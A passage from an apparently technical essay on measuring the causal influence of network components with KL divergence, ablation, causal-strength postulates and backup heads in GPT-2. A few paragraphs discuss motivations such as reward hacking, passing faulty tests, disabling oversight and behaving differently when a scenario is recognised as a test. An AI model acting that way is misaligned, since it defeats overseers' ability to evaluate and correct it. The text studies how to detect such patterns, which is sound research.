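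Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but the result shows that a small average divergence per token can go with a threefold difference in accuracy. Researchers should therefore group responses by what they end up doing rather than by whether their first words mean the same thing. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the result doesn't suggest that a single token determines the outcome.

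In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured influence this way, but they removed a sentence of the model's written reasoning instead of an internal computation. They studied 20 attempts by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it, and from the second group they kept only those that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then computed the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers, with the distribution for the removed sentence first, as in Mallen's formula. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that did calculations.

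The ranking depended on how far ahead influence was measured. When the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the most influence. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence. Sampling full continuations showed that this sentence made the correct answer, 19, much more likely. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this effect, because the model still had to do the conversion.

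Bogdan and colleagues also measured token-level effects on fixed text by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and computing the KL divergence for the tokens of each later sentence. They compared the results with a resampling measure of how much the first sentence raised the chance that the later one would appear. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects through the sentences in between. Still, a researcher would often pick out different sentences depending on which measure they used.

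### Estimating the divergence between responses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over when computing the response-level divergence. The simplest estimate samples responses from the first model and averages their log ratios. This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, even though the true divergence is never below zero. For example, estimating the trash-grabber's influence from a single action of the ablated robot has a 30% chance of drawing "grab" and giving −1.10 nats, when the true value is 1.05.

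Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend using the chain rule instead. They sample a response, compute the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, and add the results. This estimate is also correct on average, is never negative, and has a variance no larger than that of the simple estimate. It needs little extra computation because a language model calculates all its next-token probabilities anyway.

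They tested the estimators on a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews, comparing it with the model before that training. With one sampled response for each of 512 prompts, the simple method gave an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Their method gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. A third estimator, popular in reinforcement learning because it is never negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It varied so much because it includes the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which became very large for a few negative reviews that the original model would have written fairly often but the trained one hardly ever did.

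Summing exactly over the possible next tokens removes the noise from sampling each token, but the estimate still depends on which responses are sampled. If the ablated model takes an unusual turn once in a thousand responses and then behaves very differently from the default model, a sample of 100 responses will probably miss it. Estimates based on decisions are also noisy. If each model gives 100 responses and can either accept or refuse, chance differences produce an average divergence of about 0.01 nats even when the ablation has no effect. The estimate is infinite if the ablated model refuses once and the default model never does.

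*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026) gives a good example of token-level measurement. The researchers gave Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat sixty prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded at each token of a 100-token reply. (For DeepSeek they used its experts, the specialised subnetworks among which it routes each token.) They then ranked the heads by synergy, the information that two heads carry together but neither carries alone. The most synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers.

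The researchers switched off growing fractions of the heads, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with switching off heads in five random orders. In all four models, removing synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads at random. In a separate test, adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems more than adding it to random or less synergistic heads. So synergistic heads seem to matter for outcomes as well as wording, although the second test added noise to the heads instead of switching them off.

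The researchers measured the change in predictions as KL(p || q), averaged over the tokens of the intact model's replies. The ablated model wrote no replies of its own. By the chain rule, the intact model's text is the right text for this order of the divergence, but not for Mallen's. If the replies are sampled, the average estimates the response-level divergence divided by the response's length. If removing some heads makes the model start one reply in ten with a refusal that the intact model almost never gives, the measure includes the shift at the first token but almost never what follows the refusal, because the intact model's text almost never goes there. Dividing by length also means that a decisive difference of 1 nat at one token becomes 0.01 nats over a 100-token reply. To find out what the ablated model would do, a researcher has to let it write its own replies.

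### Averages, percentiles and maxima

Sixty everyday prompts are enough to compare groups of heads, but not to find a pattern that matters only in unusual contexts. If a pattern has an influence of 1.05 nats in one context in a thousand and none elsewhere, its average influence is about 0.001 nats. A pattern that raised the probability of some action from 0.50 to 0.52 in every context would have about the same average. Sixty randomly chosen prompts would also have only a 6% chance of including even one such unusual context. A researcher would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

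The mean can mislead even when every context is of the same kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found this when they tested three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. One circuit completes the Mary-and-John sentences, and another completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1694 to 16", with a later year. The third predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each input, they resampled everything outside the circuit from a second input and computed KL(p || q). A high value means components outside the circuit influence the output. The table gives the results in nats for a million pairs of inputs, matched so that the second input differed from the first mainly in the names or numbers that matter for the task.

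| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The maximum divergence for the Mary-and-John circuit is about 15 times the mean, and the worst inputs look unremarkable. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob", and the divergence is 7.07 nats. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit might be inactive in ordinary sentences but active in romantic ones, although several of the worst cases involved a basketball.

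The maximum divergence tends to grow with the number of inputs tried, and it may depend more on the replacement than on the context. When the researchers paired inputs without matching them, the mean for the Mary-and-John circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15 nats and the maximum reached 14.64. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement input, whose parameter names included "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" although that name wasn't in the original. The worst cases for the year circuit paired a late year such as 1694, which allows few answers, with an early one such as 1601, which allows nearly all. The circuit's top answer was still correct in these cases, despite a divergence of over 5 nats.

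High percentiles are more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples it takes to bound them. With 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. These guarantees hold only for the distribution the researcher sampled from, and the distribution may differ between training and deployment. Percentiles can also miss rare patterns completely. The 99th percentile is exactly 0 for the pattern that matters in one context in a thousand.

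### What "across many contexts" should mean

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* requires a highly influential pattern to matter in many contexts, but gives no rule for combining the formula's results across contexts. The post also describes two kinds of motivation with narrow effects. A sparse motivation is always present but can only be satisfied in some contexts, as when an AI always cares about passing faulty tests but only sometimes meets one. A context-dependent motivation is present only in some contexts, as when an AI exploits flaws in its reward when coding but behaves well in conversation. An average over all contexts would give both kinds a low influence.

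Averaging a pattern's influence over all contexts is reasonable if the purpose is to predict most of what an AI does. But a pattern that disables oversight whenever there is a real opportunity might be the most important one in the network, and an average would rank it below a preference for "Yes" over "Sure". It would be better to report how often the pattern is active and how much influence it has when it is. For the rare pattern, these are 0.001 and 1.05 nats. Their product is the average, and reporting them separately shows that the average is low because the pattern is rarely active.

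A pattern's influence in rare contexts also adds up over many decisions. If the cleaning robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and encounters trash in one of every thousand, then by the chain rule its trash-grabbing pattern has an influence of about 10.5 nats per day. This assumes that the ablated robot encounters trash as often as the intact one does. It might encounter trash more often, because it leaves trash lying around and keeps coming back to it. Mallen's formula would count the contexts that the ablated robot encounters.

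To measure a pattern's influence when it is active, a researcher has to find or build contexts that activate it. This is easy when the context is trash in front of a camera. For a pattern that disables oversight, the researcher would have to write scenarios in which the AI seems to have a real chance to disable it, and measure the divergence for that decision rather than for every token. These scenarios can fail if the AI recognises them as tests, because the pattern would then favour good behaviour, as the AI's other patterns already do, and removing it would change little. A low influence in staged scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the pattern would have little influence when the opportunity is real. Mallen notes that a schemer might struggle to tell staged opportunities from real ones, so such scenarios could still work against an AI that is bad at spotting them.

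## How the measure compares with general definitions of causal influence

Statisticians had proposed a very similar measure long before Mallen's footnote. In *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues set out to measure the strength of each arrow in a causal graph. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes the probabilities of Y even if every other variable is held fixed. They wanted to measure this strength because anyone who draws such a graph has to decide which weak influences to leave out.

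### The strength of an arrow

They treat an arrow as a wire that carries the value of X to Y. To measure its strength, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end a random value, drawn from X's usual distribution independently of everything else. If Y also depends on Z, its probabilities after the cut are

$$P_S(y\mid z) = \sum_{x'} P(y\mid x', z)\,P(x')$$

The strength of a set of arrows S is KL(P || P_S), where P is the original joint distribution of all the variables and P_S is the joint distribution after cutting every arrow in S.

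Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less well. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one. The arrow's strength is how much this changes people's chances of infection, given their age and whether they asked for the vaccine.

Janzing and colleagues support the definition with five postulates. They consider these natural but don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy them.

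- P0: If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows still fits the data. (Each variable must still be independent of everything except its own effects, once its direct causes are known.)
- P1: If the graph consists only of X → Y, the arrow's strength is the mutual information between X and Y, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X.
- P2, locality: The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed together.
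- P3: The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y when Y's other direct causes are already known.
- P4, heredity: If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

Simpler measures fail these postulates when two causes interact. The standard case is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch on each floor can work this way, with the light on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The probability that the light is on is then 0.5 whether the upstairs switch is up or down, so the switch's average effect on the light and its mutual information with the light are both zero. But flipping the upstairs switch always changes whether the light is on, and a graph without its arrow would violate P0.

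Conditional mutual information, calculated with the downstairs switch's position known, gives the right answer here, ln 2 (0.69 nats). But it wrongly drops to zero if someone ties the switches together so that they always match, because the upstairs switch's position then adds no information once the downstairs one is known. Causal strength is still 0.69 nats. With the switches tied, the light is always off, but cutting one wire and feeding it random values turns the light on half the time. Janzing and colleagues show that, in general, an arrow's strength is the conditional mutual information plus a correction that is zero when the causes are independent.

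### Differences from Mallen's formula

Mallen's formula removes a component, which usually means cutting all its outgoing arrows at once. Causal strength can be measured for a single arrow, such as the one from the trash detector to the grabbing routine. The ACDC algorithm is closer to causal strength in this respect because it deletes single connections.

Causal strength also compares the distributions of all the variables, whereas Mallen's formula compares only the distributions of actions. An arrow into a unit that affects no later layer can have a large causal strength, but it doesn't influence what the AI does. If one fair coin determines the values of ten other variables, its ten arrows have a joint strength of 6.9 nats, even if none of those variables affects anything else.

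The order of the distributions in the divergence also differs. Janzing and colleagues put the original distribution first to keep the measure local. By the chain rule, KL(P || P_S) is a sum with one term for each variable that has lost an arrow. Each term is an average over the original distribution of that variable's causes, so cuts elsewhere in the graph don't affect it. In the reverse order, the average would be over the causes' distribution after all the cuts, so a cut in one place could change the term for a variable elsewhere.

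This reason matters little for a single decision in a fixed context, where we compare only action distributions. It matters more over a whole episode, because Mallen's order weights each later decision by how often the ablated model reaches it. Mallen's order would also make the strength infinite for the tied switches, because the light comes on after the cut but never came on before it.

Mallen leaves the replacement value open, while Janzing and colleagues require independent draws from the usual distribution, which is a form of resample ablation. They choose this distribution because it is the only one that can be observed locally at the cut connection. As with any resampling, a pattern that is always on has a strength of zero.

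Janzing and colleagues considered channel capacity as an alternative that avoids this. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce. They describe it as a measure of potential rather than factual influence. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That objection is weaker for a neural network, where a researcher can set a component to a rare value as often as they like.

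### Averaging before or after the divergence

When the replacement is random, causal strength averages the model's outputs over all the draws and then computes one divergence. Resample ablation, as researchers usually run it, computes a divergence for each draw and then averages the divergences. The two methods can give very different numbers.

Suppose a pattern is on half the time. The AI takes some action with probability 0.9 when the pattern is on and 0.1 when it is off. In a context where it is on, a random replacement gives an action probability of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, which averages to 0.5. Averaging the outputs first therefore gives

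$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

By symmetry, the result is the same when the pattern is off, so the strength is 0.37 nats. This is also the mutual information between the pattern and the action, as P1 requires.

If the researcher instead computes a divergence for each draw, half the draws change nothing and contribute 0. The other half replace 0.9 with 0.1 and contribute

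$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

The average is 0.88 nats, more than twice as much.

Averaging the outputs first never gives a larger result than averaging the divergences. The KL divergence is convex, so its value at an average of distributions is at most the average of its values. In this example, averaging the outputs compares the original probabilities with the arithmetic mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. Averaging the divergences is equivalent to comparing the original probabilities with the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and a smaller denominator gives a larger logarithm. The gap between the two results is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 nats. The rule also holds for Mallen's order, where averaging the outputs gives 0.51 and averaging the divergences gives 0.88.

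The gap grows as the pattern affects the action more strongly. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, averaging the outputs before computing the divergences gives 0.69 nats, while computing the divergences first and then averaging them gives 3.45. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the pattern is on, which is ln 2 for a pattern that is on half the time, but an average of divergences has no upper limit.

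This is closely related to spoofing. A single draw can give the later layers strong but false information, and averaging the divergences counts the full effect of each such draw. Averaging the outputs first combines the effects of false and true information, so the result is closer to what an observer would predict without knowing the pattern's state. For Li and Janson's two-input classifier with equally likely inputs, averaging the outputs first gives a divergence of exactly ln 2, the value they considered sensible for missing information. Researchers who use resample ablation should therefore say whether they averaged the divergences or the outputs.

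### Patterns that cancel

Ablation to a constant can violate heredity. Suppose an AI is choosing between two actions that are otherwise equally likely. One pattern adds 3 to the logit of the first action and another subtracts 3 from it. These contributions cancel, so the intact AI takes the first action half the time. Setting the first pattern's contribution to zero lowers the probability of that action to 0.047, and setting only the second's to zero raises it to 0.953. Each pattern has an influence of 0.50 nats. Removing both leaves the probability at 0.5, so their joint influence is 0.

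That zero is correct for the pair, but it doesn't mean that neither pattern matters. The postulates do allow the opposite case, in which a set is strong but each of its members has zero strength. This can happen when a network contains duplicates of a pattern.

The tied switches show how independent replacement can avoid the problem. If both wires are cut and fed the same random signal, their inputs still match and the light stays off. The pair then has zero strength, although each wire alone has a strength of 0.69 nats. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer has this flaw because it preserves the relationship between the inputs to the cut wires. Janzing and colleagues instead feed each cut wire an independent random signal. The inputs then differ half the time, so the light comes on half the time and the pair has a strength of 0.69 nats, the same as either wire alone.

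Cutting more arrows can still lower the strength without reducing it to zero. If the tied switches are down 90% of the time, one wire has a strength of 0.33 nats, but the two wires together have a strength of only 0.20 nats.

But independent draws don't always preserve heredity. Suppose the two opposing patterns share a trigger that is present half the time, so they are always both on or both off. After independent draws, the action's probability is 0.5 when the draws match and 0.953 or 0.047 when they don't. These average to the original probability of 0.5, so the pair has zero causal strength. But replacing only one pattern shifts the averaged probability to 0.27 or 0.73, depending on whether the other is on, so each alone has a strength of 0.11 nats.

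Janzing and colleagues give a general proof of heredity, but one step doesn't cover this case. It takes an equation that holds for combinations of causes that occur and applies it to combinations that may never occur, such as one pattern being on while the other is off. The proof works if every combination has a nonzero probability.

Averaging after taking the divergence, which is Mallen's order, fixes this. Each pattern then has an influence of 0.25 nats, and so does the pair. The average divergence is zero only if every draw leaves the action probabilities unchanged, and some draws change just one of the patterns. Averaging afterwards is therefore more vulnerable to spoofing but less vulnerable to cancellation.

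### Influence as a reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used almost the same quantity to train agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing one another's actions. If agent k takes action a_k and agent j then acts in situation s, agent k's reward for influencing j is

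$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a_j\mid a_k, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j\mid \tilde a_k, s)\,p(\tilde a_k\mid s)\Big)$$

The sum is j's marginal policy, which averages j's action probabilities over k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. As with causal strength, the actual distribution is the first argument of the divergence, and the averaging happens before the divergence is computed. The expected reward is therefore the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation.

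Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Agents trained with this reward eventually earned more in total than standard agents, which hardly learned anything in one of the games. In one run, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so another agent could tell from these movements that there was an apple outside its own field of view.

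Jaques and colleagues also let agents send each other messages and rewarded them for messages that influenced others. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, because listeners acted on a message only when it was useful. Agents who were influenced more often tended to get higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The results were similar with divergences other than KL. But they caution that an agent might influence others through its actions in uncooperative ways. The influence reward depends only on the size of the shift in probabilities, so an agent gets the same reward for obstructing another agent as for helping it if the shift is equal.

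Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a robot arm can affect an object. Their measure, causal action influence, applies to one state at a time. It takes the KL divergence between the distribution of the object's next position after a particular action and that distribution averaged over all actions, then averages the divergence over actions. They proved that the measure's average over states is the causal strength of the arrow from action to object, provided the actions don't depend on the state.

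The measure depends on the situation, not on the action the robot takes. If the arm is next to the object but moves away, its influence is still positive, because it could have touched the object by moving differently. Seitzer and colleagues used the measure to detect when a robot arm could affect an object in a simulated pick-and-place task. It achieved an average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for checking whether the arm and object were in contact.

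A state-by-state measure is much like Mallen's context-by-context formula. Seitzer and colleagues draw the robot's actions uniformly instead of from its usual policy, and a similar choice could help with patterns that are nearly always on. Suppose the pattern that moves an action's probability between 0.1 and 0.9 is on 99% of the time. With replacements drawn from its usual distribution, its strength is only 0.02 nats. If a researcher instead turns it on and off equally often, the strength is 0.37 nats again. This still requires a known "off" value, which a researcher may not have for a motivation.

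### Criticism and later measures

Causal strength is still used. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses it to quantify the arrows in causal graphs learned from data. But Schamberg, Xie and colleagues object in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2020) that it doesn't answer a clear causal question. A doctor can learn from an average effect how much a drug changes the risk of an illness, but it is harder to say what the doctor learns from the number of nats lost by cutting an arrow, even if that number satisfies five sensible postulates.

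One of their examples is a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill makes no difference to the risk. The joint strength of all the arrows involved can't capture this total effect, because heredity requires the joint strength to be positive if any of the arrows has positive strength. Mallen's formula does better here because it measures how different the action probabilities would be in this context without the pattern. If a pattern's direct and indirect effects on the action cancelled, the result would be zero.

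They also object that the usual measures describe a variable as a whole, not any particular value of it. Winning the lottery has a huge effect on someone's spending. But if the chance of winning is one in ten million, the mutual information between the lottery and spending is below two millionths of a nat.

Schamberg and colleagues therefore propose to measure the effect of one value x by comparing the outcome's distribution when someone sets X to x with its distribution when X varies as usual. This measures how much setting X to x would "change the course of nature" for the outcome. Averaging such effects, with the other variables held fixed appropriately, gives causal strength. The reward that Jaques and colleagues used has the same form, since it measures the effect of the one action the agent took.

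A second example from Schamberg and colleagues shows that an average can hide a rare but large effect. A fair coin X normally sets the probability of an outcome Y to 0.1 or 0.9, but one time in ten a variable Z sets it to 0.5 instead. The arrow from Z to Y has an average strength of 0.04 nats. For a given value of X, the effect of Z is 0.37 nats when it intervenes and 0.007 nats when it doesn't. A safety researcher looking for a rarely active pattern would want the effect when Z intervenes rather than the average.

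Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, go further and define effects on events, such as a text being about politics, because single pixels or tokens rarely mean much on their own. Under their definition, an intervention affects an event if it changes the event's probability from what it would ordinarily be. Prompts trivially affect whether a language model writes about sport, and the definition is meant to identify which prompts do so. Defining effects on events fits well with measuring an AI's decisions instead of its wording.

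Dominik Janzing, the lead author of the 2013 paper, later proposed a measure with a different purpose in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B had arrived on time, C would have too, so B has a strong influence on C. But B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it did not inherit from A, which may be zero.

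To calculate this, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, then express the final outcome in terms of the noise alone. A variable's contribution is how much learning its noise term reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. This reduction depends on which other noise terms are already known, so they average it over all the orders in which the terms could be learned. This average is called the Shapley value. The contributions add up to the total uncertainty, so each can be given as a percentage of that total, unlike influences as Mallen defines them.

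The locality postulate rules out this distinction between inherited and original information, since it makes an arrow's strength independent of where X got its value. Both ideas are reasonable, but intrinsic contribution is a poor substitute for Mallen's measure inside a neural network. The input usually determines each component's output, so the component has no noise of its own. Its intrinsic contribution is therefore zero, and the method attributes everything to the input. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) accordingly uses the method to compare input features, such as a patient's initial health and treatment, and leaves the hidden layers out of the causal graph. For the cleaning robot, the method would attribute all of the grabbing to the trash in front of the camera and none of it to the trash-grabbing pattern.

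## Backups and compensation: influence that a single removal misses

Suppose the cleaning robot has two reasons to grab trash. One pattern favours grabbing because it expects a tidy floor to follow, and the other because it expects praise. In front of trash, the robot grabs with probability 0.95 if it has both patterns or either one alone, and with probability 0.05 if it has neither. Removing one pattern changes nothing, so each has an influence of 0. Removing both, with all the other actions treated as one, gives

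$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.65$$

The two patterns together have an influence of 2.65 nats, more than twice that of the robot's original trash-grabbing pattern, but Mallen's formula assigns none of this influence to either pattern alone.

The Shapley value would divide the 2.65 nats equally between the two patterns. The pattern removed first contributes 0 and the other contributes 2.65, so each averages 1.32 nats over the two orders. These values account for the whole effect, but they don't show that removing either pattern alone does nothing.

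### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their examples to neural networks. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Under David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, the shattering depends on a throw only if the bottle would have survived without that throw, so it depends on neither. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, although most people would say she broke the bottle.

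Lewis accepted that a cause need not pass this test, and later counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences led from it to the effect. But this definition counts too many events as causes. Mueller retells an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker.

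Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl test for dependence while holding some other facts fixed. In the preemption case, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touches the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. For simultaneous throws, their earlier definitions let us suppose that one of them didn't throw. The outcome then depends on the other's throw, so each throw is a cause. Halpern's later version holds facts fixed only as they actually were, and counts the two throws together as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes a case where the Halpern–Pearl definition seems to distinguish overdetermination from preemption incorrectly.

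Researchers can run similar tests on a network by removing the other pattern first, or by holding its output at its value in the intact network. With the robot's probabilities, the influences in nats would be as follows.

| Pattern | Removed alone | Removed after the other pattern | Removed while the other's output stays at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to grabbing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
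| One of two active duplicates | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| Active, with a dormant backup | 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |

Removing only one pattern gives 0 in every row. Removing the other pattern first distinguishes the irrelevant pattern from the rest. Holding the other pattern's output fixed identifies an active pattern with a dormant backup.

Mueller classifies the backups found in language models as preemption, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components of a language model usually add to the same logits, so removing one still has some measurable effect. Suppose each of the robot's two patterns simply added 5.89 to the logit for grabbing. With both, the probability of grabbing would be 0.99985, and removing one would show an influence of 0.24 nats. Removing both would show a joint influence of 8.2 nats,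 so single removals would still miss most of it.

Mueller also suggests that single ablations find the active component in a preemption case and miss only its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because if it fully restored the output, ablating the active component would show no effect either. The misses also would not be random, since some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others.

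### Backups found in language models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known backups in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. They identified three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. To check for others, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

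They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect after the removal. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit, excluding how later components respond to it. They called the top eight heads "backup name movers", though only four closely resembled the originals. They suspected that dropout during training had caused this backup behavior.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time, and compared the layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total change in that logit. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. They called the increased contribution of later attention layers the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers,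 which normally lower the top answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

The copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small contributes in the same way as those feed-forward layers, because it has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John sentences. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops.

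These experiments used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head was removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

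Normalisation restored very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the model scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

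Based on this, Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the network into an unnatural state. The effect is also not clearly repair by Mallen's measure, because scaling up all the logits makes the whole distribution more confident, and the KL divergence includes that change even if the correct token's logit recovers.

Ablating a group of components together can have a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, which can be a sign of redundancy. On a sorting task, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that ablating components from one group singly changed accuracy by 3.1% on average, while ablating the group together reduced it by 43.8%. The second figure is about 14 times the first, so it is evidence of redundancy only if the group has far fewer than 14 components. With 14, independent losses would add up to almost the same total.

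### Measuring a component after others have gone

A component's effect can depend on whether a researcher removes it from a working network or restores it to a damaged one. Removing the robot's tidiness pattern changes nothing while the praise pattern is present, but adding it to a robot with neither pattern raises the probability of grabbing from 0.05 to 0.95. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between these two effects an interaction, and measured it in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring the strongest name mover's normal output in a run on unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58. Replacing its output in the normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, so a researcher who used only this second test would judge the head to be about a ninth as strong.

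Because heads interact, removing more of them can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed a practical way to find backups. A researcher first chooses a set of primary components S, then measures how much more each remaining component u matters once S is gone:

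$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ removed after } S) - E(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence, so the method roughly compares Mallen's measure of influence before and after removing S. Without the subtraction, a component that was important all along would look like a backup.

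Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network. The growth in effect can distinguish them because it includes every interaction between the component and one or more members of S.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S. The task was to find the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

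| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best of the methods that use only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, with nothing subtracted | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names | 0.971 |

This is a large improvement, but the benchmark favours conditional methods. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect after removing the same three heads, which is nearly the test in the last row. Conditional co-ablation can, however, be run without knowing which answer is correct. The average precision was only 0.56, and since few of the candidates are backups, many of the highest-ranked heads may still be false positives.

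The controls are more persuasive. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were at similar depths to the name movers and did similar damage when removed. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983. They also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs to stop them compensating. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, although the random figure varied widely.

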